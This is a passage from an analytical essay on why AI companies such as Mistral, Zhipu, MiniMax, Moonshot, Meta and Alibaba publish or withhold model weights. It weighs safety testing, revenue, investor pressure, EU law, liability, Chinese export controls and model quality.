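Mistral had more hosting business to protect by then. In spring 2026 it was borrowing $830 million for a data centre near Paris, and it trained Large 4 and served the preview on its own European machines. A company with its own data centres loses more when customers run its model in someone else's. This may help explain why Mistral moved the restriction from large users to hosts, but Mistral hasn't said so. Neither restriction depends on what anyone does with the model, so the licences are evidence only of commercial motives.

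### The 23 days before Large 4

Mistral gave a safety reason for initially withholding the weights of Large 4. It promised to release them by the end of October, after security tests. Stock said the company would use the time to work with governments and trusted partners so that people could use the open weights for defence but not for attacks. According to Cybernews, government authorities and cybersecurity experts were to test a version with fewer safety restrictions. This is a sensible way to prepare an open release.

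Mistral kept its promise, but it had also been improving the model. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* reports that the published version had three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28 to 41 percent. Mistral therefore had a reason to wait even without safety concerns. In the meantime, customers could use the model only through servers Mistral controlled.

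Naming a deadline before the tests were over also showed that Mistral expected the model to pass. A bad result could still have stopped the release, and the tests may have led to changes in the safeguards. But Mistral published the weights even though it admitted that Large 4 might help with real attacks, so the danger it had found was not enough to make it withhold them.

Attackers could already download models of similar ability. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, against 56 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The preview beat MiMo on one of the index's three tests, by 82 percent to 79. After the extra training, Large 4 scored 51 on the index. Given these scores, Large 4 is unlikely to add much to the danger, though the index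 doesn't measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a company's network.

Mistral's sales pitch also makes it hard to restrict Large 4 much further. ITPro reports that the model solved 93 percent of the Cybench hacking exercises, and that Mistral said the leading closed models scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Mistral argues that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it. This is true, but a model that produces the proof also helps attackers. Mistral says the model distinguishes defensive from malicious requests and refuses 96.6 percent of the malicious ones, but that figure no longer applies once someone retrains the model.

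Mensch seems less worried about the most extreme dangers. When executives at American AI companies warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten humanity's existence, he dismissed such arguments as self-serving, according to Cybernews. That makes it less likely that such fears led him to withhold the weights of the first Large or Medium 3, although he could reject them and still take hacking seriously.

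Competition explains fairly well why Mistral has switched between open and closed flagships. Mistral kept the first Large closed when it claimed the model was second only to GPT-4, and withheld Medium 3 when it claimed the model had beaten Meta's open flagship. It published Large 4 when at least five Chinese open models scored higher on a general index. Competition explains Mistral's decisions less well than Alibaba's, because people could already download DeepSeek's R1 when Mistral closed Medium 3. But some of Mistral's customers wanted an alternative to both American and Chinese technology, so a free Chinese model may not have been a substitute for them.

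## Do investors and stock listings push Chinese start-ups to close models?

Alibaba can cover part of Qwen's losses with profits from its cloud business. Three smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, depend much more on investors to pay for training. Investors who want a return might press a start-up to stop giving away its best product. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot was preparing to follow later that year, so outsiders can compare what the three companies earned with what they released.

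Zhipu and MiniMax are under pressure to earn money. Stockopedia describes both as squeezed by research costs and by price wars against much richer companies. It adds that tension between the United States and China had reduced venture capital, so both companies turned to the stock market unusually early.

### What filings can and can't prove

A company that wants to list has to publish a prospectus, and once listed it has to publish regular results. If these documents contain false figures, regulators can punish the company and its directors, and shareholders can sue. A launch post carries less legal risk and is mainly meant to attract users, so filings are better evidence of how a company makes money and how much it loses.

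Listing prospectuses are weaker evidence of a company's motives than of its finances, because auditors check the accounts but not the promotional claims around them. Companies also warn investors about almost every conceivable risk, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about losses doesn't show that a company chose how to release a particular model because of its losses.

Moonshot has not published a prospectus. Most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from unnamed people, some of whom may gain if the company looks valuable. In August 2026, Moonshot denied a report that it would soon apply for a stock listing, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August*. A month later, three people told Reuters that it had filed confidentially, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong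 Kong IPO, sources say*.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB724 million in 2025 | About $79 million in 2025 | $1 billion a year, at the August 2026 rate |
| Largest source | Installing models on customers' machines (74%) | Its own apps (67%) | Chatbot subscriptions and business customers, split unknown |
| Adjusted loss | RMB3.18 billion in 2025 | RMB1.92 billion | Not public |
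| Best evidence | Audited results | Prospectus and a broker's report | Unnamed sources |

The revenue figure for MiniMax is calculated from the $30.5 million that Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* gives for 2024 and the 159 percent growth that CMB International's *Evolving into a one-stop AI platform* (2026) reports for 2025. Moonshot's figure is annual recurring revenue, which isn't comparable with a year's actual sales.

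### How Zhipu makes money

Zhipu calls itself Z.ai abroad, and its shares trade under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its revenue more than doubled in 2025, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, but it spent over four times that revenue on research.

Nearly three-quarters of Zhipu's revenue came from putting models on customers' own computers or private clouds. This business had a gross margin of 49 percent. The cloud business, which includes the API, was growing faster but had a margin of only 19 percent. Like Mistral, Zhipu can publish a model and still charge a company or ministry for installing and adapting it.

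Closing its models would have done little for Zhipu's 2025 accounts. The cloud business made a gross profit of RMB36 million. Even if closing the models had doubled that, the extra money would have covered only about 1 percent of the year's research spending. Investors who wanted closed models would have had to be looking to later years, when the API business might be much larger.

Zhipu presented its open models to shareholders as an asset, saying that its GLM models had consistently ranked first in the world among open-source models and that this lead gave it pricing power. KGI (2026), a broker, likewise told investors in July that Zhipu's core strategy was to balance open source with on-premises sales.

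The claim about pricing power has some support. Zhipu raised its API prices by 83 percent between the end of 2025 and March 2026, and it says demand still exceeded supply. For part of that time, anyone could host its flagship model, GLM-5. But chips were scarce, so other hosts may not have had enough capacity to undercut Zhipu. Open weights could put more pressure on its prices once the shortage ends.

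### Did Zhipu close models after listing?

Zhipu did withhold a model in spring 2026, but it was a variant, and the main flagships stayed open.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights | Zhipu's finances at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | GLM-5 | Published, MIT licence | Listed a month earlier |
| Spring | GLM-5-Turbo | Withheld | Raising prices |
| Spring | GLM-5.1 | Published | Raising prices |
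| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | Published, MIT licence | Planning a second listing, in Shanghai |
| 25 August | GLM-5.3 | Published, near-MIT licence | Worth about $66 billion in September |
| 27 August | GLM-5.3-Flash | Published, MIT licence | The same |
| 23 November | GLM-5.4 | Promised, with no date | Shares down over 85 percent from their June peak |

TechDefused's *Z.ai releases 754-billion-parameter open-source model built for hours-long autonomous work* calls GLM-5-Turbo proprietary and describes a strategy of pairing open flagships with commercial versions. Zhipu had built Turbo for OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents. In March, Zhipu also launched a subscription for agents, which had more than 400,000 subscribers within 20 days. Zhipu probably withheld Turbo for commercial reasons, since customers were eager to pay for agents and people could already download GLM-5, which presumably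 had similar abilities.

Caixin Global (2026) reported that Zhipu wanted to raise RMB15 billion in Shanghai. Two weeks later, Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2, its best model, under a licence that lets anyone sell it. This suggests that new investors were not demanding closed models.

Zhipu's existing shareholders seem to have been pleased with the GLM-5.2 announcement. Zhipu gave the model to paying subscribers on Saturday 13 June and promised the weights for the following week, according to TMTPost's *智谱：GLM-5.2将面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放*. The shares soared on Monday (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*). The download page appeared only on Tuesday, according to SemiAnalysis, so investors were reacting to the announcement. They may have cared less about the weights than about Zhipu's chance to win users from American companies that were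 raising their prices. A subscription to Zhipu's model cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans.

### A two-week delay, then one with no end date

On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay. Z.ai published the weights three days early (noze's *GLM-5.3*). A company using safety as an excuse to sell exclusive access would have had no reason to release early, but this is weak evidence because a few days' sales are worth little.

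Z.ai's licence was almost the same as the MIT licence but added a clause for companies with revenue above $10 billion. According to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, providers above that level must undergo a security review. This is an odd way to prevent misuse, because a small host with few security staff may be more careless than Microsoft. It could make sense if Z.ai was worried about how many people a large host reaches. The review would also put Z.ai in contact with the largest cloud companies, which might help it negotiate with them, but the clause as Xataka describes it doesn't require payment.

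The release of GLM-5.4 fits the idea of investor pressure better. Z.ai started selling the model through subscriptions on 23 November and said it would publish the weights after completing safety measures, but this time it set no date, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026). That month, The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* reported that Z.ai's share price had collapsed and quoted a fund manager who said investors were paying more attention to returns.

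Xataka argues that the delay is commercial, and that Z.ai used free models to become known and now charges for access, with safety as the official reason. The time between announcing a model or selling access to it and publishing its weights grew from 3 days for GLM-5.2 to 11 for GLM-5.3, and is unknown for GLM-5.4. But the models were probably also getting better at hacking, so a company acting out of caution might also have taken longer each time.

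Z.ai is also holding back the API until the safety evaluation is complete, according to Xataka. The delay loses Z.ai some revenue, but it isn't good evidence of a safety motive because Z.ai already sells GLM-5.4 to subscribers. A chip shortage could also explain the delay. In one independent test, GLM-5.4 used about 15 times as many tokens as Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so opening the API to every developer could quickly overload Z.ai's servers.

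Z.ai says a significantly larger model will be ready soon. If it publishes GLM-5.4's weights only once that model is on sale, a commercial motive for the delay will look more likely. So far Z.ai has delayed the weights, and it is too early to say it has closed the model for good.

### MiniMax's investors expected losses

MiniMax earns two-thirds of its revenue from its own apps, the best known of which is the video generator Hailuo AI. Other hosts can't easily take those customers by running a MiniMax language model, since people who pay for an app don't usually choose which company runs its model. MiniMax would risk more by publishing the video model behind Hailuo.

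In 2025, before its stock listing, MiniMax published the weights of its M1 and M2 language models but kept its Hailuo video models closed. Trading in its shares therefore can't have caused this split, though the company may have been considering a listing when it made some of these choices.

The prospectus is more useful as evidence of what investors accepted. MiniMax had lost $1.3 billion over four years and warned that its annual loss would grow significantly, mainly because of research. *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) reports that the company planned to spend about 90 percent of the money it raised on research and development. People who bought the shares had therefore agreed to wait for profits. They might still object if another company made money from MiniMax's work, but nothing in the filing suggests that they wanted the quickest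 possible return.

Investors may have lost patience. By June MiniMax was exploring a second listing on the Chinese mainland, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026), and in November its shares fell below their initial offering price. Like Zhipu, MiniMax had raised its API prices, which Caixin Global attributes to strong demand and limited computing capacity. Raising prices is a simpler way to increase revenue than closing a model that people have already downloaded.

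### Moonshot opened Kimi K3 while preparing to list

A coming listing is not enough on its own to make a start-up close its flagship. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, when it was already considering a Hong Kong listing. *Moonshot AI plans Hong Kong IPO*, a Hindustan Times article relaying Bloomberg, reports that the company started considering the listing earlier in 2026 and talked to banks before it released the model.

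Many investors were willing to fund Moonshot even though it gave away its best model, K3. The company had planned to raise between $1 billion and $2 billion that summer but raised $3.5 billion, at a valuation of $35 billion, according to The Standard. By September it was raising money at a valuation of $50 billion. These figures don't prove that investors wanted openness, because K3 was an unusually strong model and might have attracted as much money if it had been closed.

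Some investors may also gain from an open model in other ways. Alibaba owns part of Moonshot, reportedly agreed to supply it with about 20,000 Nvidia chips, and hosts K3 on its own cloud. It also competes with Moonshot, and soon opened its own flagship, apparently in response to K3. Alibaba would probably want different things from Moonshot than a pension fund would, so investors may not all press for the same policy.

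### Charging hosts instead of closing the model

The coming listing may have influenced K3's licence more than it influenced the decision to publish the model. Under the K2 licence, large companies had to give Moonshot only publicity, whereas K3's licence sets a revenue threshold that lets Moonshot ask hosts for a share of their sales. Interconnected links the new term to the cost of training and the prospect of going public.

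Such agreements can give investors much of what they would want from closure. The hosts pay for the chips, and the developer receives a share of their sales as revenue. In 2025, Zhipu kept about RMB19 of every RMB100 in cloud sales after direct costs. By contrast, if a host sold RMB100 of access and passed on 30 percent, the most that Moonshot has reportedly asked for, the developer would get RMB30 and have almost no direct costs.

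The advantage depends on how profitable the developer's own API is. If Zhipu's costs had stayed the same, an 83 percent price rise would have lifted its margin from 19 percent to roughly 56 percent. A sale on its own servers would then be worth more than a host's payment, so Zhipu would have a stronger reason to keep customers for itself. But costs probably rose during the chip shortage, and a company with no spare chips can't serve those customers.

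Zhipu was interested in similar deals before K3 came out. In its annual results, it mentioned exploring revenue-sharing partnerships with overseas computing platforms. Yet it later published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which gave it no right to a share of anyone's sales.

Investors can't be sure that income from American hosts will last, since US sanctions could forbid the contracts that provide it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

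Moonshot nevertheless aims to double its annual recurring revenue to $2 billion by the end of 2026, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

### What a comparison of three companies can show

Zhipu and Moonshot released the weights of flagship models shortly before or after major fundraising steps, so such steps don't reliably lead companies to close their models. This timing doesn't show how much influence investors had. Without them, Moonshot might have released K3 with no revenue-based restriction, and Zhipu might not have withheld GLM-5-Turbo.

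Three companies are also too few to separate investor pressure from competition. Zhipu struggled after its open rival DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, and its workforce fell from about 1,000 to 800 by mid-2025, according to Caixin Global. A company in that position may publish its models because users now expect it, whatever its shareholders prefer.

Direct evidence of investor pressure to close models would be a board minute, a shareholder's letter or a funding agreement with a condition about weights. Few such documents are public for any AI developer. Moonshot sent its shareholders a resolution in 2026, reportedly to approve its listing, but no account of it mentions weights. Musk's lawyers claimed that Microsoft limited its investment to press OpenAI to commercialise, which is closer to direct evidence, but that claim is about sales in general.

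Moonshot hopes to list in the first quarter of 2027. Its prospectus should replace the leaked revenue figures with audited ones. If it also separates hosts' payments from Moonshot's own API sales, investors will be able to see whether the K3 licence earns enough to make another open flagship worthwhile.

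## Which reasons are neither safety nor revenue?

A developer can withhold weights because of the law, because officials ask it to, because the model is disappointing, or because a public release is too much work. An analyst who considers only safety and revenue would have to count each of these reasons as one or the other. Pressure from investors to keep models closed is a commercial reason, because those investors want revenue.

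### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act gives some open models a small advantage. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, but two of them don't apply to open-source models unless those models pose systemic risk, which roughly means they could cause serious harm across the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk also have extra duties under Article 55, and the compliance guide *GPAI models* summarises these.

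| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Open model that qualifies | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

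To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and distribute the model. The Commission's non-binding guidelines also rule out making money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A licence may still require users to credit the developer or to distribute the model under comparable terms, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains.

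Many flagship models can't use the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, because it excludes models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations pose such risk, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest Chinese training runs at about twice that. The Act imposes the same duties on these models whether their weights are open or closed, so losing the exemption removes one benefit of releasing weights but doesn't in itself reward withholding them.

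The duties may still cost more to meet for an open model. A company that runs its own API can look for serious incidents in its logs, but if it releases the weights, it would have to rely on other people to report incidents on their machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the documentation costs €1 million, and that the extra duties for systemic risk cost €5 million for a closed model and €8 million for an open one. Opening an ordinary model would save €1 million, but opening one with systemic risk would cost an extra €3 million. The law would then give companies a slight financial reason to keep models with systemic risk closed, though both sums are small compared with the cost of training a flagship.

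Little evidence suggests that the exemption has decided any release. Moonshot published Kimi K3 and Meta published Muse Spark Open under licences with revenue gates. Those gates probably disqualify both models from the exemption, so neither company seems to have needed it.

A developer deterred by European law could withhold a model only in Europe. Meta did something like this in 2025, when Llama 4's licence withheld rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. The first Muse Spark's weights were unavailable everywhere, and European law is a poor explanation for withholding them from Americans.

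Legal compliance is easy to mistake for concern about danger, because the law requires some of the same tests that a worried developer would run. According to TechCentral.ie, the Commission can require assessments before release and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A company that delays a release to finish those assessments may mainly want to avoid a fine.

### Liability and training data

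If someone uses a model to cause harm, the victims may sue its developer. Publishing the weights could increase this legal risk, since the developer can no longer correct a dangerous fault in every copy. But it could also help the developer defend itself by arguing that somebody else altered the model or removed its safeguards.

European law shows why the effect is uncertain. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes a model to attract paying customers probably could not rely on that exclusion. But the directive can also make a company that substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer. The AI Act guidelines similarly pass some duties to companies that modify a model heavily, for instance by using more than a third as much compute as its original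 training.

There is little direct evidence that liability has kept a flagship closed, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because companies have good reason not to announce what they fear being sued for. Meta has reason to take lawsuits seriously. Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) reports that Meta had recently lost a case in New Mexico that could cost it nearly $1 billion, and that four other states were seeking $1.4 trillion. Jury selection in the four states' case was due to start in the same week that Meta promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2. These cases weren't about model weights, but the promise suggests that general anxiety about lawsuits wasn't enough to keep that model closed.

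A developer worried about liability might still sell weights under contracts that make the customer responsible for misuse. Mistral's private sales of Medium 3 could fit this explanation, though no public evidence shows that liability was the reason. Such sales look purely commercial to an outsider, but the contracts would help to distinguish liability concerns from commercial ones, because a company worried about lawsuits should care more about who pays damages than about who may resell the model.

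In his August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg complained about a different legal problem, writing that American developers have to obey restrictions on training data that foreign developers don't, and that US policy had to reduce this "additional friction" for American open models to lead (Business Standard, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*). He also defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Financial Express, *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*).

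These restrictions could make American open models worse, but they don't explain well why a developer would withhold a finished one, because the same data rules apply to closed models. One possible reason is that people who hold the weights can search a model for memorised text without an API provider limiting their requests, which might help a copyright owner prove what the developer trained it on. Zuckerberg didn't make that argument in the passages these reports quote. He also complained about the restrictions while releasing one open model and promising another, and looser rules would make Meta's closed models cheaper to train too.

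### What governments have asked for

The American government has mostly encouraged open weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for open models but left the choice to developers. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary review of advanced models before release. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* reports that on 4 August officials told developers the tests wouldn't cover open-weight models. If so, a company that wanted to avoid the review had a small extra reason to publish its weights. Meta released Muse Glimmer six days later, too soon for that news to have prompted its development.

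The clearest case of the US government restricting a model is its reported request that OpenAI limit access to GPT-5.6. That model was closed anyway, so the request doesn't show that officials have kept any weights private.

China has encouraged open models too, but with more emphasis on control. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and openness. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the next part of the speech was about security and control, and argues that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance these with openness. Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that the Reuters report relied on three unnamed people and that the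 limits might apply only to future models.

On 16 October the ministry formally proposed requiring developers to get a licence to export the weights of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters, were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or rank in the world's top 10 on certain measures. Foreign customers could still use these models through an API or app without an export licence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry suggested that exports of open-source technology might be authorised automatically.

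Only a temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), explains that companies must register when they license weights for use abroad, but that registering isn't the same as getting an export licence. It is less clear whether posting weights online requires registration. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

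| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Action Plan | Government policy | Encouragement |
| American exemption from voluntary tests | Reported by unnamed sources | Slight encouragement |
| Xi's speech | Public statement | Encouragement, with control |
| Chinese talks about limiting models | Reported by unnamed sources | Possible discouragement |
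| Chinese registration of exports | In force since 16 October | Uncertain for public downloads |
| Chinese export licences for weights | Proposed | Possible restriction |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the licence rules as a proposal on 3 December, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But a rule can influence companies before it takes effect. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of open models, even though it isn't doing so now.

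A developer that kept a large model behind an API to avoid needing a licence would look commercially motivated, because it would also earn API revenue. Its motive could equally look like safety, because the ministry justified the controls by citing the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In ChinaTalk's view, the rules for frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

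Government pressure should affect several Chinese developers at about the same time. It doesn't explain well why Alibaba withheld model weights in the spring of 2026, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing the weights of their best models. Transpacifica concludes that Alibaba was probably following its own strategy.

Government pressure is a weak explanation for Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights in November, although the timing fits better. Alibaba launched the model the day after the consultation closed, and a week later Z.ai gave no release date for GLM-5.4's weights. But the draft rules exempt models that are already public, so, as ChinaTalk points out, developers had a reason to publish before the rules became final. If Alibaba had wanted to open Qwen4-Max and feared the new licence, it should have released the weights quickly. Officials may have privately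 asked it not to, but there is no public evidence of this, and Alibaba had been withholding the weights of Max models since 2025. If the final rules allow automatic licences for open releases and Qwen4-Max still stays closed, government pressure will be an even weaker explanation.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it. Meta used the model, which had nearly 2 trillion parameters, to help train the smaller Llama 4 models. It published the smaller models' weights straight away but never published Behemoth's. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because staff doubted that the model was enough of an improvement on earlier ones.

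A developer has good reason not to publish a disappointing flagship model. Anyone could test it against cheaper rivals, and a poor result might put off customers and recruits. If the developer holds the model back, it can keep improving the model before release.

Revenue doesn't seem to explain why Meta withheld Behemoth. Meta didn't sell access to the model either, and the reported doubts about its quality came two months before the reported talks about a closed replacement. An outsider could still take Behemoth for the first model Meta withheld to make money, because Meta later launched Muse Spark as a closed model. An outsider could also assume a safety motive, since a huge model that never appears may seem too dangerous to publish, and that explanation is more flattering to its developer than failure.

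The best way to distinguish these reasons is to check whether the developer offers the model in any form. A company that withholds weights for revenue would likely sell access, while one that thinks the model is poor would likely keep it out of its own products too. A company that withholds both weights and access because of danger would likely have a hazard finding, and Meta published none for Behemoth. Disappointing performance is the most likely reason Meta withheld Behemoth, though the evidence comes partly from unnamed sources.

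A model's poor quality can be a reason either to withhold its weights or to release them. Business Standard links Meta's retreat from open models to the bad reception of Llama 4, while *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta may have returned to them to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of its rivals'. Both could be right, since a company loses little revenue by giving away a model that is useful but too weak to sell well. But a model that barely improves on its predecessor may not be worth publishing at all. Because poor quality could explain either decision, using it to explain a particular one requires evidence about the model, such as its internal test scores.

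### Size and the work of a release

Very large models are also less useful to the public. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, Behemoth's weights alone would take up about a terabyte of memory and Kimi K3's about 1.4 terabytes. Muse Glimmer needs only 24 to 32 gigabytes, so it can run on a good laptop.

As with GPT-3, size is a poor reason to withhold weights altogether, because companies with enough hardware can still use them. Citing size can also hide a commercial reason. Most outsiders who can run a very large model are big companies, so a developer that says hardly anyone could use the weights may be worried about the few who could. If size were the real obstacle, the developer should still publish its smaller models. Meta withheld the first Muse Spark although it described the model as small and fast.

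A release also takes work. Engineers have to prepare the files, make the model run on other companies' software and hardware, and answer bug reports. Lawyers write the licence, and safety staff may need to test the model without the filters that protect the hosted version. If this took 20 people two months and each cost $1 million a year (again, invented numbers), the release would cost about $3.3 million, roughly 0.002 percent of the $145 billion that Meta might spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. That cost would hardly deter Meta, but those 20 people might otherwise be working on its next model. Losing 20 people for two months would hurt a start-up with 200 employees much more.

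Staffing problems explain delays better than they explain permanent closures. They may account for part of the nine weeks Meta took to publish Muse Spark 1.2, and the word "performance" in Wang's October statement could conceivably refer to similar problems. The departures from the Qwen team might also have left fewer people to prepare releases.

From outside, a delay to get a model running on other developers' software can look like safety testing or a deliberate head start for the paid version. The timing of the release should distinguish these explanations. If the software work caused the delay, the developer can be expected to release the weights once the model runs properly, whether or not it has a better model to sell. Engineers often add support for a new model to public software before its release, so the dates of those changes can show whether the work was still under way.
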